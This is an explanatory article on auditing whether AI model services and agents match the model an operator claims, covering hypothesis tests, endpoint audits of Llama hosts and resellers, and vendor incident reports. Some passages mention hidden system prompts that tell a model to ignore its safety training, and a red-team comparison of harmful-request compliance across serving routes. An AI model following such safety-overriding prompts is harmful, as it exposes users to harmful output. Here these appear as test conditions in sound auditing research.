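# Testing whether an AI agent has deviated when its reference policy is only partly known

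## What the verifier knows and what a test can promise

Most people use large language models through a service run by someone else, the operator, who states which model is answering. A customer, regulator or researcher who wants to check that statement, the verifier, usually cannot inspect the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier who sends prompts and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of individual tokens (small pieces of text), but sees neither the model's weights (the trained numbers that define it) nor the machines it runs on. The operator can save money by serving a smaller model, or may reroute requests to another model when demand is high. AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, raise the same problem, except that the verifier has a log of actions instead of text.

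Different models choose differently, so a statistical test can in principle detect a substitute (a different model served in place of the claimed one). But the same model also chooses differently depending on how the operator runs it.

### One set of weights, many honest behaviors

Suppose an operator claims that a named model handles refund requests for a shop. The agent either approves each request or escalates it to a human, and the verifier sees only these choices. A policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation. The reference policy is the policy the claimed agent should have, such as an 80% chance of approving a routine request and a 20% chance of escalating it. It depends on the model's weights and configuration, which covers everything else that shapes the output: the instructions, the sampling settings, whether the model reasons before it answers, the number format,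 the software and the hardware.

Temperature, a sampling setting, is the easiest of these to work out by hand. The model gives each option a score, and the gap between two scores determines the odds. If approval scores 1.39 above escalation, the odds of approval are e to the power 1.39, or 4 to 1, and the agent escalates 20% of the time. The model divides the scores by the temperature before computing the odds. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap, which makes the odds 16 to 1 and lowers escalation to 5.9%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, which makes the odds 2 to 1 and raises escalation to 33.3%. At temperature zero, the agent always takes the option with the higher score.

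Real agents often write many tokens before they act, which makes the effect of temperature on the final action hard to predict. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) varied the temperature of three models from 0 to 1 and found that their cooperation rates hardly changed. A verifier has to measure the effect on the claimed model and the task at hand.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text, can matter far more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had models play a game in which players contribute toward a shared target. Groups of Qwen3-235B reached the target in every game without a hint in the prompt and in no game with it. Rewording the prompt cut Grok 4.20's average total contribution from 35.1 to 20.6, while the other four models' averages changed by at most 1.0 under rewordings or at temperature zero. In the refund shop, a sentence such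 as "escalate when in doubt" could plausibly raise the escalation rate from 20% to 50% with no change to the weights.

Reasoning mode and even the names of the options also affect what a model chooses. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked models to choose between two lettered actions in a simple game. When Gemma 4 answered at once, it picked the action listed first in 78.4% of replies. When it reasoned first, it picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies for one role in the symmetric version of the game. Qwen3.8, answering at once, chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F.

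Rounding also causes variation between runs, called numerical nondeterminism. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a graphics processor adds a long list of numbers slightly changes the sum. That order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows two runs of a model on the same question that diverge at one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%. Both runs used temperature zero, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have". A shift of that size in the refund agent's scores would move its escalation rate at temperature 1 from 20% to about 22%.

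The companies behind the commercial models in Foster's experiments do not publish all their sampler settings. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adds that independent services hosting open models choose temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them.

### Two errors and three measures

In the easy case, the verifier knows that the temperature is 1 and the escalation rate is 20%. The null hypothesis, the statement under test, is that the operator is honest. The verifier worries about a substitute that escalates 40% of the time, logs 20 comparable requests, and decides to reject the operator's claim if eight or more are escalated. An honest operator reaches eight with probability 3.2%, which is the test's false-accusation rate. The substitute reaches eight with probability 58%, which is the test's power.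 Lowering the threshold to seven would catch more substitutes, but it would also accuse 8.7% of honest operators, above the usual ceiling of 5%, written as α.

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Eight escalations in 20 give a p-value of 0.032. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most α keeps the false-accusation rate at or below α.

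The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the substitute divided by their probability under the reference. Each escalation multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each approval multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For a log of eight escalations and twelve approvals, the ratio is 2⁸ × 0.75¹² ≈ 8.1, so the log is about eight times as probable under the substitute as under the reference.

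How hard two policies are to tell apart depends on the distance between them. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event, here 0.2. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per action when the substitute is acting, here 0.105. At that rate, the likelihood ratio takes roughly 29 actions to reach 20, which has a logarithm of 3.0. Closer policies take longer to tell apart. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, calculate that a test needs 280 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a false-rejection rate of 5% and 95% power.

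### Evidence that survives constant checking

A verifier who monitors a live agent will not want to fix the number of actions in advance. But each time the verifier checks a p-value, there is another small chance of a false accusation. Ramdas and Wang point out that under typical tests, someone who recomputes the p-value after every observation and stops once it falls below 0.05 is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

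E-values avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is an e-value when the null contains a single distribution. In the refund example, an honest operator produces the factor 2 with probability 0.2 and the factor 0.75 with probability 0.8, so the expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

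The rule is to reject when the e-value E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Markov's inequality shows why this is safe. Whenever E reaches 1/α, the product αE is at least one, and otherwise it is at least zero. The probability of reaching 1/α therefore cannot exceed the average of αE, and for an honest operator that average is at most α:

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

Put in numbers, if honest operators reached 20 more than one time in 20, those cases alone would push the average above one.

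Ville's inequality extends the guarantee to a verifier who looks after every action. If E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on is the running product of such likelihood ratios, then for an honest operator

P(E reaches 1/α at any time, however long the log) ≤ α.

Ramdas and Wang explain e-values as bets. A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20 dollars, no matter how they decide when to quit. The agent's actions don't have to be alike, and its next situation may depend on everything it did before, as long as the verifier can calculate the reference probability in each situation as it arises.

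With 20 actions, the guarantee reduces power from 58% to 40%, because the rule "reject at 20" requires nine escalations instead of eight. In return, the verifier may keep collecting data. In the coin example, a sequential test that stops as soon as the likelihood ratio rises to 20 or falls to 0.05 needs fewer than 140 flips on average under either hypothesis, compared with 280 for the fixed design.

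### When more than one behavior is honest

Everything so far rests on a simple null hypothesis, which specifies a single exact distribution. Cai and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the service's actual output distribution equals the specified one for every prompt. Suppose the operator is honest but runs the refund agent at temperature 2. The agent then escalates a third of the time, and the test that rejects at eight escalations has a 34% chance of flagging the honest operator, not 3.2%. The null hypothesis is misspecified because it leaves out the distribution that an honest operator produces. E-values don't protect against this. The average factor per action is now 1.17, above one, so the evidence against the honest operator tends to build up as the log grows.

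The remedy is a composite null hypothesis, which allows any distribution in a stated set. *API-TAIL* defines an operator as honest if at least one configuration in a set of legitimate ones generated the responses. For a finite set, Berger gives a simple rule in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980; journal version 1982). The verifier tests each member separately at level α and rejects the whole set only if every member is rejected. Berger was thinking of goods such as upholstery fabric, which a buyer should accept only if it passes separate tests of strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. The same rule works here because both null hypotheses have the form "at least one of these statements is true".

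The proof takes two lines. Suppose that the honest operator's true configuration is number j on the list.

1. The event "every member is rejected" can happen only if member j is rejected, so it is no more probable than the rejection of member j.
2. Member j is the truth, and its own test has level α, so that probability is at most α.

Berger's rule needs no correction for multiple testing, so the level for each test doesn't have to become stricter as the list grows. Running many tests raises the risk of a false accusation when any one rejection is enough to accuse. Berger's rule accuses only when every test rejects, so, as *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) puts it, there is only a single opportunity to reject wrongly.

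For a refund agent that may run at any of three temperatures, the separate tests look like this.

| Temperature | Escalation rate | Escalations in 20 needed to reject at 5% | Chance that an honest operator at this temperature reaches that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 4 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 8 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 11 | 3.8% |

The verifier now accuses only at eleven escalations or more. The false-accusation rate stays below 5% at all three temperatures, but power against the substitute falls from 58% to 13%. An operator at temperature 1 faces only about a 0.06% risk of false accusation, much less than the 5% the verifier was willing to impose. *Familial inference* (2022) notes that tests of this kind are generally conservative in this sense, although Berger gave conditions under which the rate reaches α exactly.

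More data can restore the power. With e-values, the verifier computes one for each member of the set and takes the smallest, which is an e-value for the whole set. Against the 40% substitute, the hardest member to reject is temperature 2, where the divergence is 0.0097 per action, so reaching an e-value of 20 takes around 310 actions instead of 29. Including more members protects honest operators, but any member that resembles a substitute makes that substitute slower to detect.

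The proof assumes that the true configuration is on the list and that the operator sticks to it. An operator who sends some requests at temperature 1 and others at temperature 2 might escalate 25% of the time overall, which matches no row of the table. A test tuned to detect a rate of 25% could eventually reject all three rates and flag that operator for deviating, unless the verifier had added such mixtures to the list.

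### Three kinds of ignorance

What the verifier should put into the null hypothesis depends on what exactly is missing.

Sometimes the verifier has a list of options but does not know which one applies. For example, the operator may have approved four system prompts, or may offer the model in two number formats. Berger's rule applies directly here, and the main task is to make the list complete.

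Sometimes the verifier knows the form of the policy but not the value of a parameter, such as a temperature somewhere between 0.5 and 2. The verifier cannot test infinitely many possible policies one at a time, but can use the split likelihood ratio test instead. Allowing a whole range of values can also leave a test with no power against some substitutes. If only the three listed temperatures are possible, enough data will distinguish a substitute that escalates 25% of routine refund requests from the claimed model at each of them. If any temperature in the range is allowed, the substitute behaves on these requests exactly like the claimed model at temperature 1.26, so no number of them will expose it. Other kinds of request might, because one temperature has to explain all of the agent's choices. For example, if the claimed model at temperature 1 has odds of 9 to 1 against escalating a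 second kind of request, the substitute must also escalate about 15% of those to avoid detection.

Sometimes the reference is also slightly wrong in a way nobody can specify, because of rounding, a software update or an imperfect estimate of the policy. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, handle such an error by widening the null hypothesis to every distribution within a total variation distance ε of the reference. They widen the alternative in the same way, so ε must be less than half the distance between the two original policies. The refund agent and its substitute are 0.2 apart, so ε must be less than 0.1. At 0.1, an honest operator and a substitute, each with the largest permitted error, could both escalate 30% of the time.

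Whether an error is small in this sense depends on the configuration. The two sets of word probabilities that Yuan and colleagues recorded are about 0.03 apart in total variation, so a modest ε would cover them if the model sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0, one run always continues with "know" and the other with "have", so the distance is 1, the largest possible, and no usable ε covers it.

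## Commercial Llama services tested against reference weights

Llama is a family of language models whose weights Meta publishes. Many companies sell access to Llama models, and because anyone can download the weights, a verifier can run the claimed model locally and compare its replies with the company's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) made this comparison in the summer of 2024 for 31 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one operator. The paper shows the method at an early stage, with a list of two honest behaviors that differ only in number format.

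### Comparing two sets of replies

The verifier chooses a set of prompts and collects about ten replies per prompt from the service and ten from the reference weights. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. The null hypothesis is that both sets of replies come from the same distribution. The test needs only samples, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate the probability of any reply.

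Counting identical replies would be the simplest comparison, but long replies almost never repeat word for word. Gao and colleagues instead take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. This count is called the Hamming kernel. From it they compute the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average agreement between two reference replies) + (average agreement between two service replies) − 2 × (average agreement between a reference reply and a service reply).

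If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. In the refund example, each reply is a single action. The reference policy escalates 20% of the time, so two of its actions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The substitute escalates 40% of the time, so two of its actions agree with probability 0.52. An action from the reference policy and one from the substitute agree with probability 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

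Comparing outputs position by position can miss differences between models. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another chooses "yes" or "no" for each word by a separate coin flip. Both say "yes" half the time in each position, so their MMD is zero even though they behave quite differently.

Even an honest operator's samples will give a nonzero MMD, so the verifier has to know how large it gets by chance. The verifier can simulate an honest operator by drawing both sets of replies from the reference weights, computing the MMD, and repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. This takes a lot of local computation, and Gao and colleagues generated 15,000 replies per prompt from the full-precision models.

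The other way is a permutation test. The verifier pools the two sets, randomly splits the replies into two new sets, recomputes the MMD, and repeats. If the operator is honest, the service and reference replies are interchangeable, so the MMD of the real split should be similar to those of the random splits. This test needs no extra samples, though it can reduce statistical power, and like the first procedure it can't correct a wrong reference.

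With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against the changes that Gao and colleagues simulated. These included watermarking, which biases word choice so the operator can later recognize the text, and quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. Power varied greatly between models. The test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B in 93% of trials, but a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2 9B in only 12%. When Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with themselves, the test wrongly found a difference 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

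### The audit of 31 endpoints

The audit covered four Llama models at nine companies. Gao and colleagues counted an operator as honest if it ran a model in either 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and they did not need to know which. They computed a p-value against each format and rejected only if both were below 1%, which is Berger's rule for a list of two. They tested the smaller models on Wikipedia passages, coding problems and general instructions, and the larger ones on Wikipedia passages alone. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if they rejected in at least half of the repeats. Each test cost at most a dollar.

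The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks AI's four. It flagged none at Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI, Replicate or Anyscale. Two of the eleven were borderline: the test rejected Amazon's Llama-3 70B in 58% of repeats and Groq's Llama-3.1 70B in 59%.

Tests on local copies of the models measured how often this procedure rejects an honest operator using one of the two permitted formats. The intended rate was 1%. The actual rate was at most 4% in nearly every case. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B in 32-bit numbers, which the test rejected 10% of the time on the coding problems. An endpoint had to fail half of its repeated tests to be flagged, so a 10% rejection rate would rarely have led to a flag.

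Permitting the second format and lowering α from 5% to 1% both reduced the test's power. On the Wikipedia passages, power fell from 62% to 30% against a watermarked Llama-3 8B and from 30% to 7% against an 8-bit version. An operator can also hide a substitute by using it only part of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit Llama model into those of the original and found that when 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test rejected about as often as it would for an honest operator. The 20 endpoints that passed may therefore include some that had changed the model.

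Apart from the number format, the null hypothesis fixes the whole configuration. Gao and colleagues asked every service for a temperature of 1 and sampled their local copies at the same temperature. When they compared the reference at 1 with the same weights at 0.5 or 1.5, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 97% to 100% of trials. An honest operator whose software ignored the requested temperature would almost certainly have failed the test.

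Gao and colleagues had to infer the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. The standard Llama-3.1 template includes the current date, but the token counts the services reported for each prompt matched the older Llama-3 template, so they used that one for their local copies. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template with the date. A verifier who reused the summer's reference samples that autumn would have compared Together's service with a configuration it no longer used.

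Two operators had disclosed changes that the null hypothesis did not allow for. Together AI said it quantized models, and Fireworks AI said it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests. All of Together's endpoints passed, but one of Fireworks' failed. If caching caused that failure, the audit flagged a practice that Fireworks had disclosed.

### Ranking each reply among local ones

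Sending the same prompt ten times is easy to notice, and a dishonest operator could route such requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the service only once. For each prompt, the verifier also generates 100 replies locally, scores all 101 replies, and records the rank of the service's reply.

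The score measures how unpredictable a reply is under the reference model. At each position, the model ranks all tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the reply, so a reply made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

If the operator is honest, all 101 replies are independent draws from the same distribution, so the service's reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds for every prompt, however the scores are distributed. If ties are broken at random, the ranks over many prompts should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1.

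Suppose the refund agent's escalations score higher than its approvals. Under the reference policy, approvals occupy the lowest 80% of the scale and escalations the top 20%. Each approval gets a random rank between 0 and 0.8, and each escalation gets one between 0.8 and 1, so an honest agent's ranks are spread evenly across the scale. The substitute escalates 40% of the time, which puts twice as many ranks as expected in the top fifth and 0.75 times as many in the rest. These are the factors that each escalation and each approval, respectively, contributed to the likelihood ratio.

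To measure unevenness, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n ranks and compares each with the position it would have if they were evenly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. The verifier rejects the operator's claim if ω² is larger than it would be for uniform ranks in all but 5% of cases.

The argument works only if the local replies come from the operator's exact configuration. An honest refund agent at temperature 2 escalates a third of the time, so a third of its ranks fall in the top fifth and the test eventually rejects it. Zhu and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the sampling settings. They consider sensitivity to these settings an advantage, because a verifier should be able to detect when a service ignores the temperature a user chose.

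A different score can make a rank test less sensitive. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) compares scores based on the claimed model's own token probabilities with scores from a classifier trained to tell models apart. With the probability scores, the test rejected every session in which only the temperature had changed. The paper concludes that probability scores test for the exact configuration and classifier scores test for which model is answering.

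Zhu and colleagues average power over every share of requests the operator might divert to a substitute, from none to all. On ordinary user conversations, their rank test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. Neither test did much better than chance against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, another open model. The rank test's highest averages, 0.86 to 0.90, were against hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training, although those experiments used genuine weights.

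Harmless system prompts also made both tests reject. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights and sampling settings of five small models fixed and added one of three system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The MMD test rejected in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank test in 8. A single space was enough for the MMD test to reject three of the five models. The rank test rejected all five with the customer-service prompt. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely.

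Zhu and colleagues also applied both tests to commercial services. As a control, they ran the same models on a different type of GPU from the one that produced the reference replies. The table shows how often each test rejected.

| Model | Where it ran | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Locally, on a different processor | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Locally, on a different processor | 5.8% | 13.8% |
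| Gemma-2 9B | Locally, on a different processor | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |

The paper treats only rejection rates above 50% as a significant deviation, so the three controls pass. But the MMD test rejected all three more often than the intended 5%, and the rank test rejected one of them nearly twice as often.

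The Mistral endpoint at Hugging Face failed the MMD test every time because it left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every later character by one position, and the Hamming kernel compares characters position by position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test's rejection rate dropped to 21.1%.

### Why more data makes a wrong reference worse

Collecting more data normally makes a test more reliable. When the reference is wrong, more data makes false accusations more likely.

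A test is consistent if its probability of rejecting tends to one, as data accumulate, for every distribution that differs from the reference. Write P₀ for the reference, P₁ for the distribution that an honest operator actually produces, and n for the number of observations. Consistency means that

P(reject after n observations from Q) → 1 for every Q ≠ P₀.

If the operator's configuration makes P₁ differ from P₀ at all, then P₁ is one of those distributions Q. The test is therefore sure to flag this honest operator, because of the same property that ensures it will catch every substitute. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, call this the budget paradox.

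For example, suppose a verifier runs the claimed model without the operator's system prompt and finds that it takes a certain action 50% of the time. With the real system prompt, the honest agent takes it 53% of the time. By the normal approximation, a two-sided 5% test rejects when the observed share in n trials is more than 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.98/√n away from 0.50.

With 100 observations, the test rejects if the agent's share is above 59.8% or below 40.2%. The honest agent's share has a mean of 53% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so it has an 8.7% chance of exceeding the upper limit and a 0.5% chance of falling below the lower one. As the number of observations grows, both limits approach 50%, while the agent's share approaches 53%.

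| Observations | Shares that the test accepts | Chance of accusing the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 47% |
| 3,000 | 48.2% to 51.8% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | more than 99.9% |

The chance passes one half at about 1,070 observations, where 0.98/√n equals the gap of 0.03. A gap of 0.003 would require a hundred times as many. Lowering α from 5% to 1% only delays the problem, to about 1,840 observations for the 0.03 gap.

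Counting a service as deviant only when at least half of the repeated tests reject does not solve this, because it sets an unstated tolerance that shrinks as the verifier uses more observations per test. The honest agent in the example would be expected to pass with 1,000 observations per test and fail with 1,200, although its behavior is the same.

Gao and colleagues' simulations show the same effect. Their test distinguished an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B from the original in 30% of trials with ten replies per prompt, and in 96% with 50. The extra replies increase statistical power if the operator promised full precision, but if the operator openly offers an 8-bit model and the verifier has the wrong reference, they raise the false-accusation rate from 30% to 96%.

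Adding the missing configuration to the null hypothesis stops the rise but reduces power somewhat. In 2026, Lu and colleagues found that both tests rejected honest coding services that had switched reasoning off in every audit. *API-TAIL* recalibrated both tests to accept a broad list of honest configurations, and they then never detected an operator diverting 10% of 200 requests.

### What a flag establishes

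A flag in the 2024 audit is good evidence that, on the prompts and dates tested, the service's replies were distributed differently from those Gao and colleagues got by running Meta's weights. That may be enough for a customer who needs to reproduce research results to choose another service. But the flag is weak evidence about the cause, because a smaller model, a different template or a missing space can each produce the same result.

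A flag also doesn't mean the service is worse. Gao and colleagues scored some of the endpoints on coding problems. Fireworks' flagged version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 68%, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. The 16-bit reference, which counts as honest, solved only 39%, while Amazon's flagged version solved 52%.

The size of the difference is more informative than the verdict. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it solved none of the coding problems, compared with 17% for the reference. Its replies also varied less. When asked to continue a citation, it named the same publisher and year in all three of the paper's examples. A low temperature could explain the repetition, but probably not the score of zero. Something in the configuration or the model was seriously different, and a customer would have reason to complain even without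 knowing the cause.

A verifier needs evidence from outside the test to narrow down the cause. Wang and colleagues used the token counts that services report. If a service counts more tokens in a prompt than the verifier sent, the operator has probably added text. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, 44% reported counts that did not match the model's official template. They then tested nine endpoints, five of which showed extra tokens. The MMD test rejected all five, and the rank test rejected four.

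Hidden prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the rejections, because each test also rejected three of the four endpoints without extra tokens. Nobody outside the companies knew which model the nine endpoints were running, so no one could say which rejections were false accusations. Wang and colleagues caution that a rejection does not prove substitution or misconduct. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that a test of replies alone cannot distinguish a substitute model from an added search tool or another change in how the operator runs the model.

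## Services that differed from their reference by fault, by choice or by fraud

Engineers who could inspect the software serving a model have found why some services behaved differently from the model they advertised. Researchers who audit resellers from outside see only replies, bills and response times, so they have to guess the cause. The cases with a known cause show that an accidental fault can closely resemble the substitution of another model.

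### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and sells access to the models, and other vendors serve the same weights. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that performance varies between vendors and that customers have no easy way to check it. The company therefore built a benchmark for tool calls, the structured requests an agent sends to other software to run a search or edit a file. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the benchmark sends a vendor a fixed set of conversations and compares each reply with a stored reply from Moonshot's own service.

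One of the benchmark's scores, F1, combines the share of the vendor's tool calls that fall where the official service also made one with the share of the official tool calls that the vendor reproduces. A score below 100% need not mean a fault. Two runs of the honest refund agent agree only 68% of the time, so a perfect copy of it would also be expected to agree with it only 68% of the time. To interpret a vendor's score, the verifier needs to know how closely two runs of the official service agree.

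Some gaps are far too large to be due to chance. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Moonshot's service had answered 1,286 of 4,000 requests with a valid tool call, while the engineer's copy did so for only 218.

The engineer found three faults. vLLM discarded a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which Kimi's template then pasted into the prompt as literal code. Finally, vLLM discarded tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format. After Moonshot corrected its template, the copy made 1,007 valid calls and reached an F1 of 83.6%, but another 318 calls were invalid.

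Part of the remaining gap came from Moonshot's side. Its service renames old tool-call identifiers before the model reads them, and a component called the Enforcer prevents the model from calling tools that the customer has not offered. The reference therefore included software that was not part of the weights and that vendors did not have, so a vendor who ran the published files faithfully could still fall short of it.

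An outside tester with only the first set of results would have correctly concluded that the vendor's service differed from the official one. The tester might also have wrongly inferred that the vendor was running a smaller model.

Moonshot later drew a similar lesson. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. The company responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and setting a fixed cutoff for unlikely tokens in its own service's reasoning mode, but widespread differences remained between its service and others. Its newer test suite first checks whether a vendor enforces the required settings, and only then runs benchmarks that expose particular faults. For example, long mathematics answers reveal damage from quantization that short answers do not. A vendor that fails the first stage has a known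 configuration error, so nobody needs to guess about its model. But Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, and its official service is the standard by definition, even where the service does things the weights alone do not.

### Faults in Anthropic's own service

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Some accused its developer, Anthropic, of deliberately degrading it to save money. Willison (2025) recorded the accusation and the company's denial. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) attributes the problem to software bugs. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 from August 26 to September 5.

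Anthropic eventually identified three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour.

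A fault that affects 16% of requests is hard to detect from outside. Suppose 16% of refund requests reach the substitute that escalates 40% of the time, and the rest reach the claimed model. The overall escalation rate is 0.84 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 23.2%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference is then about 0.0031 per action, compared with 0.105 when every request reaches the substitute, so the likelihood ratio takes around 970 actions to reach 20 instead of 29. Few customers would send that many comparable requests during the worst hour.

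Odd characters are much better evidence. If the claimed model produced an odd character in one of every 100,000 replies, a single occurrence in 100 replies would have a p-value of 0.001. A verifier who checks only average quality would miss that occurrence.

Claude's weights are secret, so an outsider's only reference was the same service at an earlier date. A customer who had saved replies from July could have shown that the service changed in August, but not whether the change was a fault or a deliberate downgrade.

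Complaints returned in 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code, its coding agent, and two related products. The company had resolved all three by April 20. It found no fault in its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. A verifier who tested only the API would have cleared the operator, even though Claude Code's users were right that something had changed.

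In both episodes, the accused company provided the explanation. Its dates and lists of affected products are specific enough for customers to compare with their own logs, but customers cannot use those logs to check its statement that it never degrades models intentionally.

### One version label, two behaviors

The same model can also behave differently depending on the route a request takes. In June 2026, a researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, once directly to Google and once through the marketplace OpenRouter. Both copies of each request were sent at the same time, with the same system prompt and a temperature of 1. Eleven other models graded the replies. By their median rating, 57% of the replies through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of those directly from Google.

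The researcher then compared two routes within OpenRouter. OpenRouter labelled both as Google services, and both reported the same dated version of the model. On 25 of 99 requests, one route complied while the other refused. The reverse never happened, so random variation between runs would not explain the difference.

Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters made little difference, so they were not the cause. Some refusals cited a numbered rule that did not appear in the researcher's prompt. A hidden instruction in the serving software would explain this without any change to the weights, but the model could also have made up the rule. The experiment could not determine which component differed, and it gave no reason to suspect deceit. It also showed that a dated version is not a stable reference, since the share of requests that this version accepted on OpenRouter fell from 57% to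 19% in twelve days.

### Unofficial resellers

Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in places where the official service is unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited eight models at each of three shadow APIs, or 24 endpoints. The reference for each model was its official service.

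The main method was LLMmap, which sends a model a set of questions and finds the closest match among 60 known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one they advertised. Three more matched the right model, but their replies were unusually far from the official service's.

To limit configuration differences, Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts for both services, set the temperature to zero where possible, left reasoning effort at its default and averaged benchmark scores over three runs. These steps equalize the settings a customer can control, but not a reseller's hidden system prompt or its limits on reasoning and reply length.

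They also tested the method on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance does not explain the eleven failures. But the test varied only the model, so it did not measure how often LLMmap flags a reseller that serves the right model with an extra prompt or a lower reasoning limit.

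The eleven failures are not equally convincing:

- One reseller's GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves and found that it scored 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4% for the official GPT-4o mini. The reseller charged 9% more than the official price. Substitution is a good explanation here.
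- At two resellers, DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat. The two names refer to DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on and off, so this is a difference in configuration. It still matters to a customer, since at one of these resellers the AIME score dropped by 39 percentage points. A missing setting could cause it as easily as a wish to save money.
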